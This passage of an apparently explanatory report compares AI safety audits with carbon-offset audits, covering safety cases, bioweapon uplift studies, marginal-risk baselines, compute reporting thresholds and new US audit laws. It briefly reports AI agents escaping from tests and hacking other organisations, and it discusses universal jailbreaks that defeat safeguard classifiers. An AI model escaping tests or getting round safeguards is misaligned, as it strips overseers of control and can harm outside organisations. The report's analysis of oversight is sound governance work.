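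Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena it. A less political remedy would be to let a second evaluator repeat the analysis on the same data, under the same duty of secrecy, and publish whether it agreed. Anthropic would not have to reveal its methods to competitors, and readers would no longer depend on a single team's judgement. A second analysis would still not protect against false or selectively chosen data. In Gujarat, that took unannounced factory visits.

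### Two attempts at professional standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of evaluation groups that includes METR, has drawn up a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access, and openness about its methods. It does not specify how to test a model. Such a standard can expose arrangements like the one behind FrontierMath, but it cannot make a weak test meaningful, just as accrediting carbon auditors could not correct California's forest averages.

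Brundage and colleagues are more ambitious. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole |
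| AAL-3 (not yet feasible) | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Company-wide risks, with greater confidence |
| AAL-4 (not yet feasible) | Enough evidence to expose deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between the two. METR had much more access to internal data than ordinary model testing involves, but it examined one question and depended on the company to supply the data. Publishing such a level with every audit would at least warn readers that the auditor had assumed the company was honest. Carbon credits don't carry that warning. C-Quest's credits looked the same as any others until the company disclosed the alleged false surveys.

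To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They have not settled how auditors should be paid.

The offset record gives little reason to expect much from disclosure and waiting periods alone. Accreditation and rotation did not make audits reliable at Verra or in Gujarat. False reports in Gujarat fell sharply under a combination of random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements.

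Two of the paper's other proposals come closer to that package. The first is for companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of the quality of the audits. The second is for a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body could do for AI what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, provided it could see the unredacted evidence and repeated part of the work instead of only reading the reports.

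The proposals would give auditors more say over criteria than they have in carbon markets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the approach a company has chosen. This would address the weakness that allowed Kariba's forecast and California's averages to be accepted. It would also make audits less consistent, because two AI auditors with different criteria could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

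Evaluators helped write both documents. METR belongs to the forum behind AEF-1, and staff of METR and Apollo Research are among the co-authors of the paper on assurance levels, though not every co-author endorses every claim in it. Project developers similarly drafted many of Verra's methodologies. Evaluators have less to gain from lax rules than developers did, but they benefit from rules that they already meet or that create demand for their services.

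Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge, and to have access to information such as how a company allocates its compute. Under those terms, METR rather than Anthropic would have decided whether to drop the check on safety spending.

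## Safety cases and the baselines they rest on

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it checks a safety case, an argument that the company's models are acceptably safe. Many safety cases depend on an estimate of how much harm people could do without the model.

### From claim to evidence

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote a complete safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of such harm above a set threshold. The researchers split this claim into narrower ones, and split those again, until they could support each with a test result, a company procedure or an expert's judgement. A reader who rejects a narrow claim can trace which other claims depend on it.

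Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a real example. In one chapter, Anthropic argues that its models add "very low but not negligible" risk of someone making a known chemical or biological weapon. The chapter is not arranged as a tree of claims, but it gives some support for most of the claims in the example above.

| Claim in the example | What Anthropic offers |
|---|---|
| Serious added risk can come only through a known route | Consultations with outside experts, which led it to concentrate on germs that could cause a pandemic |
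| Tests of the safeguards are at least as tough as a real attack | Over 100 approved hackers a month try to get past them, for up to $45,000 per method |
| The company fixes weaknesses before anyone can exploit them | An estimate that making a biological weapon takes months, but no fixed deadline for repairs |
| The safeguards stay in place | A description of the safeguards and of the users exempt from some of them |

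The main safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The hackers who test them earn money by finding faults, so their incentive is the opposite of a carbon auditor's. Clymer and colleagues add that testers should not own shares in the company. This testing is better designed than carbon auditing, though Anthropic still chooses the eight questions that the hackers try to get answered.

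Other parts are softer. In the example, several branches end in the words "expert assessment", including the one on whether the estimate of risk is cautious enough. That estimate is a subtraction:

**added risk = risk with the guarded assistant − risk with no assistant**

Each risk equals the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the damage from a successful attempt. Safeguards lower the chance of success by taking up attackers' time. If novices have to spend three weeks getting past the classifiers, they have three fewer weeks for the attack itself, and more of them give up.

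Suppose that 20 novices a year try to make a weapon, and that 1% would succeed without AI while 1.2% succeed with the guarded assistant. The assistant then raises the expected number of successes from 0.20 to 0.24 a year, an increase of 0.04. But if only 0.6% would have succeeded without AI, the increase is 0.12, three times as large, even though every test of the assistant and its safeguards gave the same result. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

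### What the comparison group can use

Researchers can estimate part of this difference with an uplift study, in which people with and without the model attempt a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with internet access but no Claude model scored 25%. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Every plan still contained critical failures.

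The ratio of the two scores was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards. If the comparison group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic also reported results for two weaker models, so we can calculate how Opus 4 would have looked against a stronger comparison group, assuming all three models were measured against the same 25% baseline.

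| Comparison group has | Its score | Opus 4's score divided by it | Points gained with Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, no Claude model | 25% | 2.5 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 38% | 1.6 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.5 | 21 |

The measured gain falls by nearly half from the first row to the last, although Opus 4 is the same in each. The first row estimates what Opus 4 adds to internet access, and the second estimates what it adds to a model that was already on sale. The last row uses Sonnet 4 as the baseline, which came out together with Opus 4, so it shows only what the stronger of two new models adds to the weaker. All three comparisons are reasonable, but a company that leaves out the first will seem to have added less risk. Even the first row may not be a true no-AI baseline, because Anthropic says only that the comparison group couldn't use Anthropic's models and doesn't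 mention rivals' chatbots.

Turning a written plan into a weapon is also hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Nobody received a protocol or a list of the right materials.

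Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They did worse with DNA, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

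Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The comparison group could watch the same demonstrations as the group with AI, which left less for AI to add. The same models would probably have looked more dangerous if the comparison group had only had a textbook.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of comparison group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet, but gave them questions and coding problems instead of laboratory work. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which comes out higher than a ratio of percentages. On one long virology exercise, AI made no clear difference.

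An AI developer seeking reassurance could therefore cite the laboratory trial, and a critic could cite the quiz. The trial is closer to the real threat, but it doesn't show that today's models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic alone has released several stronger ones since. An attacker may also have more than the trial's eight weeks. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that novices lack hands-on skill. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success doesn't show how many others would fail, but a safety case about catastrophes has to allow for the exceptional novice as well as the average one.

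### When a rival has already released it

Many AI developers now assess marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Developers apply the idea inconsistently. If the baseline includes rivals' models, a marginal-risk clause can let a developer release a model, or relax its safeguards, because a competitor already offers something similar.

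Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

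The new clause applies when Anthropic thinks systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to go ahead partly because other companies' systems pose that risk anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about other companies plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic separately promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known weapons, which makes the clause milder than it would otherwise be. It also did not need the clause in February, when it rated both its own added risk and the industry-wide risk for such weapons as very low.

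Marginal risk and additionality both depend on whether an outcome would have happened anyway, but developers want opposite answers in the two cases. A wind farm's developer wants to show that the benefit would not have occurred without the project, while an AI developer that relies on marginal risk wants to show that the harm could have occurred without its model. Both gain from a pessimistic baseline, because a forest project earns more credits if the trees would otherwise have disappeared, and an AI model seems to add less risk if the world is already dangerous. An auditor of a marginal-risk claim should therefore check whether the developer has exaggerated the existing danger. If the claim rests on a rival's model, the auditor should confirm that the model is as capable as the developer says, available to the same people, and about as easy to misuse.

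The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) deals with models whose files anyone can download. It recommends comparing them with existing tools and with companies' closed models, and proposes lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. But a closed model may have classifiers and a company that can ban users, while someone who downloads a model can remove its protections, so two models with the same test scores can pose very different risks. The framework also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

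Marginal risks may also fail to add up to the total risk. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, which together raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the other two would remain. The three marginal risks sum to zero, although AI has tripled the chance of success. Verra's newer forest rules prevent the equivalent mistake by dividing one regional forecast among all the projects. Anthropic's requirement to also assess industry-wide risk serves a similar purpose, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that it gives the company a way to signal when that risk is unacceptable.

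Comparing each new model only with the previous one also hides risk, because small increases add up. In Anthropic's trial, Sonnet 3.7 scored about 1.5 times as high as the internet group, and the newer Opus 4 scored about 1.6 times as high as Sonnet 3.7. Both ratios are well below the 2.8 threshold, but Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the internet group. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. It works better there because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model often adds to what is already available.

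One solution is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do otherwise, for example "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Rivals' later releases don't change that baseline. The comparison becomes less useful for deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, but it shows how much risk the industry has added since then.

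### How a safety case goes out of date

A forest credit loses its value if the trees burn, but a safety case can fail in more ways. The company may update the model, or a customer may train it further and weaken its refusals. Someone may publish a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any question. Users may connect the model to new tools. Better testing may also show that the model was always more capable than earlier tests showed.

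Weak testing was one concern in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model that Anthropic released later in 2026. In one biology task, the human participants had two to three hours, while the model had about $50 worth of text. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources, and wanted to see whether a larger budget would raise the model's score. They also noted that only three experts had given feedback on the model's usefulness for chemical weapons. They still agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapons.

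Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing its safeguards while the model is in use, and to correct any serious weakness within a month. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared after release, but risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to carry out an attack. A correction within a month was therefore fast enough. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be far too slow for an attack that takes days.

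Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic's policy does not say that an old conclusion expires if the next report is late. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed work.

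The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on an uplift result from the older Opus 4. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for models that might not need the stronger safeguards, and Opus 4.6 already had them. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it leaves the report with less evidence on how much harm the newer model could do if the safeguards failed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the same setting stopped the logging that might have exposed the problem. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had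 no obvious explanation, plus a sample of 30 from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic has since changed its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". An expiry date would not have helped, because the claim that the safeguards were in place was already wrong on the day of publication. An outside reviewer who read only the report would have missed the gap. The method that worked in Gujarat, where a second team took its own measurements, might have caught it. A tester could send harmless trial requests through every route to the model and see which ones the classifiers blocked.

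A safety case's criterion can change as well as its evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat that concerns it, which may be true. But a carbon developer can't rewrite Verra's methodology on its own authority after seeing its project's results. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules but argues for a much higher bar, especially when a model is about to reach the limit.

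### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team had written the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

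The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but this was evidently not enough. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, this assumption led the people involved to collect old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for ways it might not be. The ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

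Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Serious design flaws had lain dormant for years, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* lists that rupture among the warnings that should have been a "wake up call".

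The carbon auditors in earlier sections mostly had a financial reason to approve a claim. The Nimrod's safety case could have failed without any such incentive, since nearly everyone involved already believed its conclusion. AI developers can make the same mistake when they argue from a clean record. Mowshowitz thinks that part of Anthropic's August case on misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) amounts to little more than "our experience suggests this". A few years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

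Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument is easier to attack than an unexplained assurance, and the response to Anthropic's reports supports them. Mowshowitz accepted some of the August report's numbered claims about misalignment and rejected others. One rejected claim was that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from a widespread flaw it had not noticed; Mowshowitz argued that a company can hardly contain a problem it doesn't know about. METR found that the February report's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion. Both objections were possible because Anthropic had set out its reasoning, which a certificate that said only "low risk" would not have included.

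The Nimrod also had a written safety case, but its independent adviser failed to challenge it. An explicit argument helps only if someone competent tries to find its flaws. Anthropic already pays hackers to defeat its classifiers, and it could offer similar rewards to outsiders who find a false claim or a missing hazard in its risk reports.

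## Reporting the computing power used to train models

A training compute figure is easier to audit than a safety case because an AI developer can calculate it from records, without estimating what would have happened if the model did not exist.

### Where the laws draw the line

Nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends training compute as an indirect but objective substitute for testing that lets regulators intervene early. Developers reserve their chips well before training starts, so they usually know in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold.

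The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the most serious risks. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps to identify which models are general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the higher compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. The developer may seek an exemption by arguing that the model is unusually weak for its compute, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

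California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. They place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The briefing adds that New York's law covers a model only if the compute cost more than $100 million. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary.

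From January 2027, large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their points of contact with the Illinois emergency management agency. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and from 2028 developers must also hire an outside auditor every year. But a developer that wrongly decides the law doesn't cover it won't hire an auditor who could find the mistake. New York City has the same problem with employers who decide its hiring law doesn't apply to them.

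*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined compute rules in three jurisdictions and found that all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

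The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the topics included protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, and how developers monitor models after release. She did not mention compute. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

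In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

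The AI Office has therefore been more active than New York City's consumer department, which mostly waited for complaints. But its most prominent cases concern risk assessment, and part of the dispute is whether the Act's research exemption covers internal tests. In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute. They pointed out that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

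The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for catching unreported compute. A large training run needs many chips and engineers, and at least some of those engineers would know if the company had left the run out of a report.

### Working out the number

Most of the compute usually goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. For a standard language model, developers use this approximation:

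**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the model.

A hypothetical model has 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and trains on 4 × 10¹³ tokens.

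6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A pre-training run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below the American one. The developer then spends another 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶. California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original run, so the model now exceeds its threshold. A developer that reported only the pre-training would understate the total by just 9%, yet would appear to have no duties under that law.

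The approximation is meant for models that use all their parameters on every token, but many large models use only a fraction. If the hypothetical model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its pre-training would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold.

The guidelines also let developers start from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved**

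Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average 40% of this speed, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the American threshold. If they average 37%, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below it. An auditor can check the number of chips against invoices, but needs detailed logs from the training run to check their average speed.

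The EU accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Verra's error limits are much tighter, but they did not address inflated baselines, so an estimate made under the EU's looser limit could still be more reliable.

### What developers have to count

The EU's general rule is that developers count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this to particular cases.

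| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught staff something | No |
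| Testing the model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

Discarded synthetic data can add a lot to the reported total. Suppose a developer wants 10¹² tokens of good synthetic text, so it has a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters generate 10¹³ tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so the total is 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must count all of it, not just the tenth spent on the text it kept. If the whole experiment fails and the developer uses none of the text, it counts none of this computing power. An abandoned training run would apparently also be excluded, as long as no parameters or data from it end up in the final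 model.

Some cases still need judgement. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks down their training compute using the EU's hardware method. The developers included 32 chips that scored the models' answers throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a scoring model but do not list the compute for running one, so including these chips was the cautious choice. For the largest model, the developers based the share of peak speed that the chips reached on measurements from training a smaller model. An outsider can repeat the calculation but would need the original logs to check its inputs.

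### A sum without a baseline

Subtracting from a baseline magnifies errors in carbon credits. Training compute is a sum, so an error in one part has a limited effect on the total. If the developer of the hypothetical model misjudges the compute used for reinforcement learning by 20%, the total changes by less than 2%.

Unlike a carbon developer, an AI developer gains from misreporting only if the lower figure moves the model below a threshold. Gujarat's auditors reported many factories just under the legal pollution limit, and regulators could look for a similar cluster of models just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Such a cluster would be weak evidence of misreporting, because there are few frontier models and a developer can legally stop training just below a threshold.

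The weak point is leakage, which takes several forms with compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the smaller one took 9 × 10²⁴, the smaller model is below the EU threshold, although it may have learned much of what the larger one can do. The developer must count the compute used to generate any non-public training text, but not the compute used to train the larger model. This rule has a practical basis, since a developer that distills another company's model may not know how much compute went into it.

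Two companies can also split a model's training compute between them. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.19 × 10²⁵ crosses the threshold, yet neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could decide otherwise.

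Moving training abroad is less useful because the AI Act covers models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. Verra, by contrast, lets forest projects ignore leakage into other countries. A developer may still escape some duties under the Act by keeping a model for internal use. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies the Act's exceptions for internal deployment as a further difficulty.

The fastest-growing gap in reporting may be the compute that developers and customers use to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses roughly a hundred times as much compute, but its reported training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attached any duty to the compute used to run a model.

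### Checking a developer's figure

Companies evidently keep the necessary records, since Anthropic gave METR figures for the compute used in each stage of training. An auditor with similar access could calculate the total from the model's design and again from chip-hours, then ask the developer to explain any large difference. To look for undisclosed runs, the auditor could add up the compute used for training, research and customers and compare the sum with what all the company's chips could have supplied. These checks would work best if the company logged its compute use as it went, because nobody can repeat a large training run just to measure it.

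Cloud companies could supply a second set of records. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports from cloud providers whose clusters had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider's records would show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer did with them.

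Electricity use gives a rougher check. Suppose each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Over 100 days they would use about 100 gigawatt-hours. A utility bill far above or below this would justify further questions. But the bill would also include any electricity the data centre used to serve customers, and it would be hard to tell from the bill whether the chips ran at 37% or 40% of their peak speed.

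*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two would also ban computing above a certain speed, which inspectors could check by counting chips. The lower speed limit, 10¹⁹ operations a second, is about what 10,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. Those chips would need more than three years to reach the same proposal's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a company could hardly break the training limit quickly without first breaking the speed limit.

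Inspectors would have to find the chips, however. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that 101 groups of chips, each small enough to escape monitoring under one proposed agreement, could together match the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. At an internet speed of 100 megabits per second, spreading 10²⁵ FLOP of training across many sites would cost about three times as much as doing it in one place, which a determined company or government could afford. A register of large data centres would therefore catch ordinary training runs more reliably than hidden ones.

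Outsiders can estimate training compute without the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, has done this for models whose developers did not publish the figure. The table compares two of its estimates with figures from two other developers, all as listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
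|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Developer | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 210% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Developer | 380% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 660% | 66% |

The EU expects developers, who have their own records, to estimate the compute used in training to within 30%. Epoch's estimates are probably less accurate. GPT-4 would still exceed the EU threshold unless Epoch's estimate was more than twice the true figure. The finding that GPT-5 falls below the American threshold is less certain, because the model would exceed it if its true compute was 52% higher than Epoch estimated. Regulators can use estimates like these to choose which developers to question, but not to decide close cases.

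### Accurate figures and dangerous models

The table also suggests that the American threshold missed some very capable models. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, would not qualify as a frontier model in California. DeepSeek-V3 is below even the EU threshold, and reporting its compute accurately would not change that.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated in two opposite ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that pace, frontier models go from the EU threshold to the American one in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If they halved it every year, an equally dangerous version of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take only 1.25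 × 10²⁵ in 2029, far below the American threshold.

Compute is also a poor guide to what kind of ability a model has. For example, under the EU guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even though it exceeds the 10²³ FLOP criterion. Two language models trained with equal compute can also differ in their training data, tools and the strength of their safeguards.

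*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using compute thresholds to trigger an audit or risk assessment before training begins. *Beyond Training* similarly finds them useful for a first screening but not for governing what happens after training. Screening by compute is sensible as long as regulators can also act on models it misses. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. To designate such models well, the AI Office has to know what they can do, which takes far more work than checking a compute figure.

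## The 2026 American rules on hiring AI auditors

In 2026, American officials began to rely on private auditors to check whether AI developers' safety controls work. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. In September, six companies promised President Trump they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and they have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December.

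| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Left open, so normally the developer | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer | Left open, but the auditor may accept a reasonable fee | The company |
| What are the criteria? | The act, including the developer's own safety framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The company's own controls |
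| Who sees the report? | State officials, and the public in redacted form | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |
| Who checks the auditor? | No dedicated body | A state agency, after a complaint | Nobody named |

### The Illinois audit

SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must assess whether the developer has complied with the act and how good its internal compliance controls are.

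An auditor can check some of this against records. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, so the auditor can compare the date of the report with the company's internal messages. Even this takes some judgement, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred.

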